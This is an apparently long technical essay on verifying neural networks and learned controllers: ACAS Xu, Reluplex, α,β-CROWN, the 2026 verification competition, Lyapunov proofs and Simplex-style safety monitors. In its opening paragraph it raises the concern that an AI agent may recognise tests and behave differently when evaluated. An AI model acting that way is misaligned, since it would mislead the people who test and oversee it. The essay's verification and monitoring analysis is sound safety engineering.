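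The agent's ability to recognise when it is being tested creates a further difficulty. When telephone engineers opened an amplifier's loop to measure it, the circuit responded to each tone just as it would have in service, and Nyquist's theorem depends on that. If an agent behaves differently under test, the measurements describe a different loop from the one the customer will run. Human employees also behave differently when a manager is watching, and employers deal with this through unannounced checks. But employers can assume that employees will rarely mistake the real office for a fake one, whereas an agent might mistake real use for a test.

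Finally, many of the harms that worry people are single acts. A hunting engine gave its owner many swings in which to notice the fault, whereas an agent can send a message or delete a database once. Suppose each action carries one chance in 100,000 of doing something grave and irreversible. Over 10,000 actions, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

A language-model agent could commit a harmful act and then immediately return to its assigned task, and it would count as stable if stability only meant returning to the task. Stability ideas are therefore most useful for harms that build up through feedback, such as cheating that spreads or a summary that becomes more wrong each time the model rewrites it. To rule out a single harmful act, an engineer has to show that the system never enters a forbidden state, which requires an exact description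 of the forbidden states and of everything that could lead to them.

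## The aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu

Two aircraft on a collision course are a much simpler plant than a city street or a software project. The forbidden state, less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, can be written in one line, and the equations of motion in a few more. This simplicity is partly why a small network for avoiding mid-air collisions became the standard example in neural-network verification, although it was only a research prototype.

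Every large airliner carries a system that warns its pilots of nearby traffic and advises them how to avoid it. The next generation is called ACAS X, and its version for drones, ACAS Xu, advises turns to the left or right. The designers treated encounters between aircraft as a problem in probability, computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks could replace the table and fit in less than 3 megabytes.

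### One property of the networks

The system takes seven inputs. It uses two of them to choose a network: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers divided into nine steps. The chosen network receives the other five.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft, the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
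| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the drone's | −π to π |
| v_own | Speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Each network outputs five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 units between its input and output. Each unit, called a ReLU unit, multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. Each network has about 13,000 weights and constants.

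Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that such networks should have. One is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". As inequalities, whenever

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. They proved this for all 42 networks that the property covers.

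### Splitting a network into linear cases

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its total along unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether a linear formula ever violates a set of inequalities. To verify a property, a program therefore looks for a violation in every combination of on and off. The property is proved if the program finds no violation, and any violation it does find is a counterexample that an engineer can inspect.

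For example, take one input x between −2 and 2, and two units:

A = max(0, x + 1) and B = max(0, x − 1).

Let m = 4A − 8B + 1 be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for a turn. If m is always positive, the network never advises "clear of conflict".

| A | B | Where this happens | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x from −2 to −1 | 1 |
| on | off | x from −1 to 1 | 4x + 5, at least 1 |
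| on | on | x from 1 to 2 | 13 − 4x, at least 5 |
| off | on | nowhere | |

The property holds. But the number of combinations doubles with each unit, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems quickly.

The program, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases by delaying the choice between "on" and "off" for each unit. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. Reluplex assigns a trial value to every quantity in the network and temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same unit five times. Checking the head-on property took about 1,240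 splits per network.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
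| Large vertical separation, last advice weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |

The 35 violations in the second row came from a fault in the specification. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable even when the intruder was far away. The violation in the fourth row was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

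### Bounding many cases at once

Newer verifiers begin with a rough estimate and refine it only where they have to. In the two-unit example, A is never below 0 and B is never above 1, so m is at least 0 − 8 + 1 = −7. This is true but too weak to prove that m is positive. Straight lines give a better bound. Over the whole range, A stays on or above the line (x + 1)/2, and B stays on or below the line (x + 2)/4, so

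m ≥ 4·(x + 1)/2 − 8·(x + 2)/4 + 1 = −1.

That still isn't enough, so the verifier splits on B. If B is off, m = 4A + 1, which is at least 1 whether A is on or off. If B is on, x is at least 1, which forces A to be on as well, and m is at least 5. The proof needs only these two cases, because the verifier doesn't have to determine the state of A when B is off.

The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that it passes such lines through the whole network, layer by layer, and splits only the regions where the bound is inconclusive. It can handle tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines to improve the bound. In the example, a slope of 1/2 works best for the line under A, while a slope of 0 would give −7 at one end of the range.

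### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 problems, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

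Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems include the 45 cases of the first property in the earlier table, on which Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network, counting only the networks for which it found an answer.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Filters for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
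| Predictors of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |

The overall 94 percent depends on which problems people submitted. Nearly a third of them are the chatbot filters, and without these the winner's share is 91 percent. Other submitters deliberately chose hard problems. The winner solved 63 percent of one set of 60, which used image classifiers trained to be easy to verify but favoured the properties that had taken longest to check. On the traffic signs, the tools solved problems only by finding counterexamples and never proved that a property held.

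The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The winner handled a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties for that network let only a single pixel of a picture vary. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the multiplications inside them are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU unit is. They share a basic design with language models, though they have only two or three layers. The properties are also narrow. A proof shows only that changing every pixel of one particular picture by up to 1/255 of its range cannot change the answer.

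The largest language models whose sizes are public have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Even a verifier fast enough for such a model would need a property to check, and nobody has written down a property for AI agents that is equivalent to keeping aircraft 500 feet apart.

The chatbot filters show one way around the size problem, which is to verify only a small network. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network uses 30 numbers to classify it, for instance as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The submitters rephrased each sentence in various ways and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof for a box shows that the small network classifies every point in it correctly. The winner found proofs for 418 boxes and counterexamples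 for the other 662. But the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new phrasing of the question could fall outside the box.

### Whether to believe a verifier

A verifier is a program and can have faults. Developers at Stony Brook University created the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but the evidence that its proofs are correct comes mostly from tests. If a tool reports that a property holds, the judges can show that the report is wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

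That check works poorly where counterexamples are rare. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while no other tool reported more than 123. The submitters had removed most of the pictures with counterexamples, and they warn that their set may not expose false proofs. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers on two other sets, so its result on the vision transformers needs independent confirmation.

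Two sets of problems test the verifiers themselves. In one, the submitters built the networks from logic puzzles whose answers they already knew. In the other, they hid counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. The winner received its only penalty on this second set. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Rounding errors

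Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A common 32-bit format holds about seven decimal digits, and in it 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. If a network starts with 16,777,216, adds 1 and then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1. Exact arithmetic gives 1 in either order, so a property that requires a positive result would hold in the algebra but fail in the program that adds first.

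In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to a trained network that violated a property the verifier had reported as proved. They also constructed networks that made a different kind of verifier give wrong results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that the first attack started its search from artificially altered pictures. The 2022 paper's attack found violations close to unaltered test pictures, within the distance the verifier had certified as safe.

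Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues had it measure the accumulated error regularly and restart from the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They wrote that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. A verifier can also require a safety margin, for example by proving that m is above 0.001 instead of above 0. This works if the margin exceeds the largest error the arithmetic could accumulate, which someone has to calculate.

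The competition changed its rules for this reason in 2026. Earlier judges accepted a counterexample if it broke the property's limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly looser version of it. A counterexample's input must now meet the conditions exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges do not use the counterexample against a tool that reported a proof. The judges run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software and acknowledge that a borderline case might come out differently on another version.

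### The network and the aircraft together

Even a perfectly computed proof of the head-on property would do little to prevent collisions, because by the time the property applies, the network's advice comes too late. At the lowest speeds it covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude and 1,800 feet apart, they will be within 500 feet in about 0.7 seconds. A strong turn that began immediately would move the drone less than 12 feet sideways in that time. The property is still a reasonable check that the network behaves consistently.

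The property also doesn't restrict the direction of the turn. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy it, but the drone would fly almost straight ahead. Whether a sequence of advice keeps the aircraft apart depends on the whole feedback loop, so an engineer has to verify the network and the motion of the aircraft together over time.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that follows every piece of advice immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Their method works backwards from the collision:

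1. Divide all the states in which the aircraft are too close into about 1.27 million small pieces, by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network for those earlier positions, and keep only the ones where it gives the advice that leads to the piece.
4. Repeat. If no earlier positions remain, that piece is unreachable. If the trail goes back to more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a near collision.

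To make the third step finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. They then only had to run the network at each grid point, which also avoided the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic inside the network. Whenever they found an unsafe encounter, they replayed it using the original network without the grid.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. They consider another case more worrying, in which an intruder is overtaking the drone from behind. The drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back into that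 path.

A third encounter points to a possible cause. The advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction θ jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", so the physical situation has barely changed, but θ, as an input to the network, has jumped across its full range. The specification of the head-on property has a similar gap. It requires ψ ≥ 3.10, which excludes an intruder with ψ = −3.12, even though that intruder is also flying almost directly towards the drone.

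Bak and Tran compared their method with random simulation. For encounters at a constant altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 17 unsafe cases. For encounters where the aircraft were losing their vertical separation, the same number produced an average of 0.07, so a tester would see no failures about 93 percent of the time. Having seen none, the tester could correctly conclude by the 3/n rule that fewer than two encounters in a million are unsafe. The simulations also missed failures at higher speeds. In 150 million constant-altitude runs, every unsafe case involved a drone flying below 453 feet per second, but the backward search found an unsafe case at 882 feet per second.

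They did prove a narrower claim, that the version with the grid is safe under all their assumptions if the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles an hour, faster than an airliner cruises, and the proof does not cover the original network, which has no grid. A maker who wanted to use the version with the grid would need something else for slower flight, such as the original table or a safety monitor.

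Designers of collision-avoidance systems could object that they never promised to prevent every collision. They judge a system by how much it reduces near collisions in realistic traffic, and no advice can always save a slow drone from a faster aircraft that manoeuvres against it. The objection is fair for the slow drone in the first encounter. It is weaker for the overtaking case, where the drone was already moving clear and the advice created the danger. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on average while causing such collisions, because the collisions it prevents offset the ones it causes.

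### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes them as detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", written in response to the EU's AI Act. Under its approach, the maker of a learned component must define the conditions in which the component will operate. For the ACAS Xu prototype, one such condition would be a range of drone speeds.

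EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. The ACAS Xu networks were trained by supervised learning to imitate a table. But a drone that followed their advice without human supervision would probably count as "advanced automation", a higher level that EASA explores in the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI.

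None of this was final by the autumn of 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still listed the 2025 document as a notice of proposed amendment and the third issue of the concept paper as "proposed".

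SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for American and European aviation, began joint work in 2019 on a standard for learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Its drafts dealt with networks that stop learning before the aircraft flies, which would exclude a controller that adjusts itself in flight, as the X-15's did. It is a process standard that covers how a maker gathers data, trains and tests a network, and documents the work. A maker could follow it carefully and still miss an encounter like the overtaking one, unless it also required the maker to verify the network together with the aircraft.

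## Learned controllers with stability proofs

Bak and Tran checked the ACAS Xu networks by tracing encounters backwards from a near collision. In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method for proving stability without tracing paths. It suits controllers that must hold a machine at a target, such as one that balances a pendulum upright, and researchers now apply it to neural controllers.

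### A quantity that always falls

The engineer looks for a Lyapunov function, as in the stability proof for the adaptive controller. It is a number V that depends on the state of the plant, and it must have three properties:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V falls along every path of the closed loop until the state reaches the target.

For example, friction keeps reducing the energy of a marble in a bowl, so the marble settles at the bottom. Checking the third property doesn't require solving the equations of motion, because the rate at which V changes depends only on the current state.

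Take a plant whose deviation x grows on its own, and a controller that can push back only so hard:

dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

The controller applies u = −2x, or the nearest value it is allowed. Try V = x², which changes at the rate 2x·dx/dt.

| Size of x | Size of the push | dV/dt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | twice the deviation | −2x² |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1, the maximum | −2·\|x\|·(1 − \|x\|) |
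| above 1 | 1, the maximum | positive |

V falls at every x between −1 and 1 except the target. For any number c below 1, engineers loosely call the set of states where V is at most c a level set. A path that starts in this set cannot leave, because V would have to rise, so it settles at zero. This is true for every c below 1, so the region of attraction includes every x between −1 and 1. Beyond 1 the plant runs away whatever the controller does, for the same reason that Stein gave for the X-29. The level sets fill the whole region of attraction in this example, but usually they fill only part of it, and a different V might let us prove stability over more of the region.

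### Searching with counterexamples

There is no general recipe for finding V, but a wrong guess can be improved. Take a loop with two states:

dx/dt = −x + 4y and dy/dt = −y.

Suppose V = x² + p·y², so that dV/dt = −2x² + 8xy − 2p·y². A learner proposes a value for p, and a verifier looks for a state where V does not decrease.

| Round | Proposed p | Counterexample (x, y) | dV/dt there | Lesson |
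|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 4 | p must be above 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | (2, 1) | 1 | p must be above 4 |
| 3 | 5 | none | | |

In round 3, dV/dt equals −2(x − 2y)² − 2y², which is negative everywhere except at the target. The loop was stable all along, and the two failures came from a wrong choice of V.

With neural networks, the learner adjusts thousands of numbers instead of one. One network acts as the controller and another computes V. Training starts with sampled states and penalises the networks wherever V is not positive or does not fall. A verifier of the kind developed for ACAS Xu then searches the whole region for violations, and the program adds any to the training data. The process stops when the verifier proves that there are none. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) traces this approach to the 2019 paper *Neural Lyapunov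 Control*, which assumed that the plant's equations were known.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) searched for a Lyapunov function for a two-joint robot arm with a neural controller. An early candidate failed in 545 separate regions of the state space, and a late one failed in only one. Hyperlyve found that last counterexample in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck didn't find it within an hour.

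Li and colleagues write in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN that training on counterexamples often needs a specially designed starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They suggest training on the verifier's own bounds. The verifier computes a guaranteed limit on how badly V could violate the conditions anywhere in a block of states, and training can adjust the networks to improve that limit directly. On a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, this produced a controller that was five times faster to verify.

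### Boxes, level sets and the hole at the target

These verifiers work on boxes, which give each state variable a range. Proving that V falls everywhere in a box does not prove that paths stay in the box. One of the systems that Yarbrough and colleagues verified is

dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y, with x and y between −10 and 10.

From the corner where both are 10, x grows at a rate of 90 and the state leaves the box at once. Solving the equations shows that x climbs to about 8,100 before it comes back. The proof does not cover that excursion, because nobody checked V outside the box.

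Yarbrough and colleagues say that Hyperlyve certifies the whole given box, which is usually larger than the regions rival tools certify. It does certify the conditions on V throughout the box, but proving a region of attraction also requires a level set of V that fits inside the box. This particular system is stable everywhere, as one can show by hand with V = ln(1 + x²) + y², yet the largest level set of that function inside the box covers only about 12 percent of the box.

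Li and colleagues solve the problem by changing the condition to be verified. For every state in the box, the verifier must show either that V is at or above a chosen level, or that V falls and the next state is still in the box. If this holds, the level set inside the box is a region of attraction.

Another gap is at the target itself, where V and its rate of change are both zero, so even a slightly loose bound fails nearby. In the first example dV/dt was −2x². A verifier whose bound is off by one millionth cannot confirm that this is negative when x is within about 0.0007 of zero. Most tools therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so strictly their proofs show only that the state gets close to it. The radius of this neighbourhood is one millionth for Hyperlyve and ranges from about 0.0001 to 0.1 for the three rival tools in the comparison.

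Hu and colleagues add a separate argument for the neighbourhood. Close to the target the loop is almost linear, and for a stable linear loop one can compute a V directly. That V also works for the real loop if the curvature of the equations is small enough. But they estimated the curvature by sampling many points and taking the largest value, so this step is not a complete proof. For one of their examples, a magnet that holds up an iron ball, the argument would still hold if the true curvature were up to 54 percent above the sampled maximum.

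### How large the verified systems are

Hyperlyve is fast because it builds V from ReLU units, which divide the state space into regions where V is linear. The slope of V is constant within each region, so Hyperlyve only has to bound the plant's equations. Checking the corners of each region is enough to show that V is positive. The table gives the average time to find and verify V on a 64-core processor.

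| System | States | Neural controller | Units in V | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 | 16 | 37 | 11 seconds |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | 42 | 3,010 | 53 minutes |
| Lorenz system | 3 | none | 48 | 10,868 | 43 seconds |
| Epidemic in 10 linked populations | 10 | none | 24 | 107 | 77 seconds |

The largest result has ten states, but it is for an epidemic model with no controller. Yarbrough and colleagues set the parameters of the Lorenz system, which is famous for chaos, so that it settles without a controller. Only the pendulum and the arm have neural controllers, which other programs had already trained. For the arm, the box allows each joint to be up to 22.5 degrees from its target.

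The number of states is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty. The epidemic model needed about a hundredth as many regions as the Lorenz system, and the arm took by far the longest because its equations are complicated. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such a V is positive away from the target is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case it is about as hard as verifying networks in general.

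Hyperlyve can list the linear regions of much larger networks. In under 16 minutes, it found 6.4 million regions in a controller with eight inputs and 512 units. But a stability proof also requires a model of the plant and a Lyapunov function V.

### Language models that propose the function

A V written as a short formula is easier to check than one represented by a network. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol propose such formulas, and a formula for the controller where the problem needed one. They checked each condition with an automated solver, which searches for counterexamples, or with Lean, a program that accepts only complete mathematical proofs. For Lean, the language model also wrote the proof and revised it after each error message. When a candidate failed, they returned it to the model with the counterexample.

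| What had to be proved | Problems | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The target is stable | 26 | 21 |
| Given starting states reach the target | 12 | 8 |
| Some set that paths never leave avoids the unsafe states | 13 | 7 |
| Given starting states never lead to unsafe ones | 54 | 45 |

Successful cases took about eight minutes on average. Solvers verified 253 of the 296 conditions in these cases, and Lean verified the other 43. The solvers alone could verify all 41 polynomial systems, but only 18 of the 40 that included functions such as sines and cosines.

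One of the safety problems shows how the work divides. The plant has two states, x and y, and its equations include a cosine. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and a boundary, the circle x² + y² = 1. The unsafe disc lies wholly outside this circle, so it is enough to show that the state always moves inwards when it is on the circle. The rate at which 1 − x² − y² grows there is

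2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (x²/5 − 7/5)·xy + (2/5)(1 + cos x)·y².

On the circle, x² and y² are at most 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x² + y² = 1. The product xy is between −1/2 and 1/2, so the third term is at least −0.7, and the last term is never negative. The total is therefore at least 0.3, so the state cannot cross the circle. The only solver that could accept this condition as input stopped after 30 seconds without a result. Lean rejected the language model's first two proofs, one for citing a theorem by the wrong name and one for applying a theorem incorrectly, and accepted the third.

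The errors did no harm because the language model did not determine what counted as a proof. Cao and colleagues also fixed the statement to be proved before the model began the proof, so the model could not replace it with an easier one. This is a promising way to use unreliable AI in safety work. People still have to get the plant's equations and the list of unsafe states right.

Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from older tools. Five of these tools had together verified 19 of 51 systems by their own rules, but only 11 of the 19 passed under the exact conditions, with no neighbourhood left out and no numerical tolerance. The other eight systems may still be stable, but they had been "verified" to a weaker standard than a buyer would assume. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems under the exact conditions.

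### When the equations come from data

Hu and colleagues start from measurements, whereas all the proofs so far start from known equations. They record the state, the command and the rate of change at many moments, and assume the plant is a mixture of functions from a known list, with unknown amounts of each. If the measurements are exact and varied enough, simple algebra gives the amounts. They then train a controller and a V with the counterexample loop, and verify both with a solver.

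| Plant | States | Samples | Units in each network | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, chaotic setting | 3 | 300 | 80 | each state within 1 of zero |
| Magnetic levitation | 3 | 50 | 80 | air gap within 1.5 mm of 7 mm |
| Inverted pendulum, noisy data | 2 | 50 | 50 | angle within 3.14 radians, speed within 2 |

In each case, the proved region of attraction is a level set inside the box. In the levitation example, the controller's last layer keeps the commanded voltage within 2 volts of its resting value, so the proof accounts for the actuator's voltage limit. But the proof does not account for any limit on how fast the voltage can change, and the Gripen crashed because of a similar limit on how fast its control surfaces could move.

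With noisy measurements, many mixtures fit the data, and V has to fall for all of them. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = a·x + u, and a measurement at x = 1 with u = 0 gives a rate of 2, with an error of at most 0.1. Then a is between 1.9 and 2.1. The controller u = −3x gives dx/dt = (a − 3)·x, and V = x² falls for every a in that range. Hu and colleagues treat the pendulum this way, with an error of at most 0.01 in each measured rate. They knew that limit because they had generated the noise themselves. An engineer with a real pendulum would have to justify such a limit from knowledge of the sensor.

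Hu and colleagues found that their worst-case treatment of noise made the proof harder as they added samples, although they still managed it with 1,000. Random errors tend to cancel as data accumulates, but a worst-case bound allows for all of them being in the same direction.

A limit on measurement error does not cover a missing term in the equations. Suppose the plant in the small example is actually dx/dt = x + x³ + u. At x = 1 the rate is still exactly 2, so the measurement fits the wrong model perfectly. According to the proof, u = −3x works from every start, but the plant then follows dx/dt = −2x + x³ and runs away from any start beyond 1.41. A second measurement at x = 0.5 would have exposed the error, since the rate there is 0.625 and the model predicts about 1. Varied data can therefore reveal a bad list of functions, but only in the range it covers. Hu and colleagues allow the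 list to include unnecessary functions, but they have no protection against omitting a necessary one.

A lag left out of the model, like the one in Rohrs's counterexample, is worse because it adds states that no sensor measures. The controllers in this section stop learning before the proof begins, so their gains cannot drift as the gains in his example did, but the lag can still make the loop unstable.

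Earlier researchers fitted a neural network to the plant instead of choosing a list of functions. To bound the network's error between samples, they assumed a limit on how sharply the plant's behaviour can change from one state to the next. The error then cannot grow much between samples that are close together, but close spacing can require a huge number of samples. At 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 samples and six need a trillion. The quadrotor problems in the 2026 verification competition also use a neural approximation as the plant. A proof about that approximation extends to a flying drone only if someone can bound the difference between the two.

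Engineers can instead treat whatever the model leaves out as a disturbance of limited size. Li and colleagues give a condition for this that a verifier can check. Suppose V loses a tenth of its value at each step and the disturbance can add at most 0.05. The loss is larger than the increase whenever V is above 0.5, and a path that starts below 0.5 stays there. This covers unmodelled dynamics of any form, as long as their effect stays within the limit. Engineers still have to find the limit by experiment and judgement, and the effect of a lag usually grows with the controller's gain.

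### Sensors and hardware

The controllers in these examples receive the exact value of every state. Doyle's regulator lost its guaranteed margin when a filter had to estimate some of the states, and Hu and colleagues list control from partial measurements as future work. Proofs for controllers that use cameras are further off, since they would need a model of how each state of the world appears in an image. Yarbrough and colleagues included a two-input version of TaxiNet, a network built to steer a taxiing aircraft from camera images, but they only counted its 280,217 linear regions.

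None of the four works reports a test on a physical machine. Hu and colleagues' levitated ball settled at the right height in simulation, but the simulation used the same equations that had generated the data. A trial with a real magnet would test whether those equations leave out anything that matters, such as sensor delay or heating in the coil.

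## Proved safety monitors around unproved controllers

Proofs about a learned controller get harder as the controller grows, and engineers have to redo them each time they retrain it. They can avoid both problems by leaving the controller unproved and putting a small program, called a safety monitor, between it and the machine. The monitor checks each command before the machine carries it out. If a command would bring the machine too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller that engineers understand well. Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture.

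### Checking the command instead of the controller

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one if a small proved program stops it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however the fast sorting is done, even if a person does it by hand.

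Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can tell in advance whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor checks the state that the command would lead to, and lets the command through if the backup could still recover from that state. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and specific to the aircraft, while its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should always stay in states from which the older laws could take over.

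According to Sha, engineers then have to prove three things: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the backup will run in time, and that it will work despite every fault they have assumed could happen. None of this depends on how the complex controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers therefore need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. This would be an advantage for driverless cars, since Waymo's school-bus fault arrived with a software update. A proved monitor that kept the car still beside a stopped bus would have covered the new release too, provided it could detect the bus.

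Even the backup can be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof about the backup with a check at every step. The backup proposes a plan for getting to safety, and the monitor simulates it. If the plan fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. This prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

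### The barrier condition

A monitor that waits until a limit is broken acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no command can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in the smaller set of states from which it can still stop in time.

Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the rate at which the brakes can slow the car. The car needs v²/(2a) to stop, so define

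h = d − v²/(2a).

The car can still stop before the wall if and only if h is zero or more. At 20 m/s, with brakes that give 5 m/s², it needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, so at 100 metres from the wall h is 100 − 40 = 60.

A function like h is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, h may fall while there is room to spare, but it must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h never decreases at the edge. The newer condition applies throughout the set, so a monitor can use it to intervene gradually.

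A Lyapunov function would also keep the car away from the wall, but only by pushing it towards one target, which the specification doesn't require. A barrier function lets the controller do anything that keeps h above zero.

Let u be the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. Then dh/dt = −v·(1 + u/a). With α(h) = h, measured per second, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a·(h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s on a dry road this gives the following limits.

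| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
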